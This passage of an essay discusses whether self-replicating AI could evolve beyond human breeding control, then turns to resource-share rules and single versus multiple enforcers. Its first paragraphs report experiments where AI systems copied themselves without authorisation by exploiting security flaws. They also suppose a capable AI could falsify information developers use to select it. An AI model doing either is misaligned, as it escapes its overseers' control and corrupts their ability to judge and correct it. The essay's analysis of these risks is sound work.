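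Once AIs reproduce without supervision, nobody allocates their resources. In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry similarly distinguish "breeder" from "ecosystem" scenarios, but they are less confident in the breeders. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, farmers selected for traits that didn't affect their control over reproduction, whereas AI developers select for intelligence, which might affect it.

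Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, add that developers can judge a complex AI only by its behaviour, and so may miss rare but catastrophic failures. They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without authorisation by exploiting security flaws. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, answers that breeders bred animals successfully for thousands of years without understanding genetics. That is true, but a capable AI might falsify the information developers use to select it, which cattle could not do.

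Both sides would ban the release of self-replicating agents. Boudry expects that people would need domesticated AIs to hunt down any feral ones. If feral copies doubled every month, the hunters would have to delete half of them each month to keep the population steady, and a single missed copy could become a billion in two and a half years. Rana and Singh (2026) point out in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that regulators also need a measurable way to tell when an AI system has become able to evolve.

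### The case for letting shares move

When goals are fixed, nobody can win converts, so a good value system can spread only by outgrowing the others. A rule that froze everyone's share of resources would prevent this. If people who enjoyed cruelty owned a tenth of the world's resources, they would keep a tenth forever. Someone who was a thousand times richer than a neighbour when the rule took effect would stay a thousand times richer, even if they had stolen the money.

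MacAskill raises a related worry. Moral progress may depend on new people growing up without too much pressure to share their elders' views, and designed successors might never have that freedom.

Letting shares move also allows the economy to grow faster, and some of the movement is hard to object to. If a group spends its money on music and its share shrinks, it has the music in return. Taxing its thriftier neighbours to restore that share would let it keep the music and get the money back. A strict freeze would also have to forbid or reverse large gifts between groups.

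But how fast a value system grows is a poor guide to how good it is. It can grow because its holders are patient and have accurate beliefs, or because they are willing to take what others won't. Letting the shares of different value systems change gives better values a chance to spread, but doesn't make it likely that they will.

A guaranteed minimum is a cheaper compromise. In the tax example, 0.1 per cent of the fast group's income is enough to keep the slow group's share from falling below 1 per cent, and shares above that level can still change. Another option is an institution that resists all changes except those from sources its members endorse, such as voting or moral reflection. Finnveden and colleagues think such an institution might be good. Fixed goals are compatible with it if they include a way of revising opinions.

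All of these rules need an enforcer, and the enforcer might fail. Bostrom accepts that a singleton could increase the risk of a permanent, oppressive global regime. MacAskill fears that the people most likely to become world dictators are unusually cruel and manipulative, and that they would face no outside pressure to improve. Finnveden and colleagues are unsure whether a highly centralised world would be more vulnerable to hacking.

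Dividing power among several enforcers helps only if one failure doesn't bring down the rest. Suppose any government has a 10 per cent chance of becoming tyrannical. With a single world government, there is a 10 per cent chance that everyone lives under tyranny. With ten independent governments, the chance that all of them become tyrannical is one in ten billion, but the chance that at least one does is 65 per cent. Ten governments are therefore much safer than one if the others can contain a tyranny, but much more dangerous if a single tyranny can outgrow and conquer the rest.
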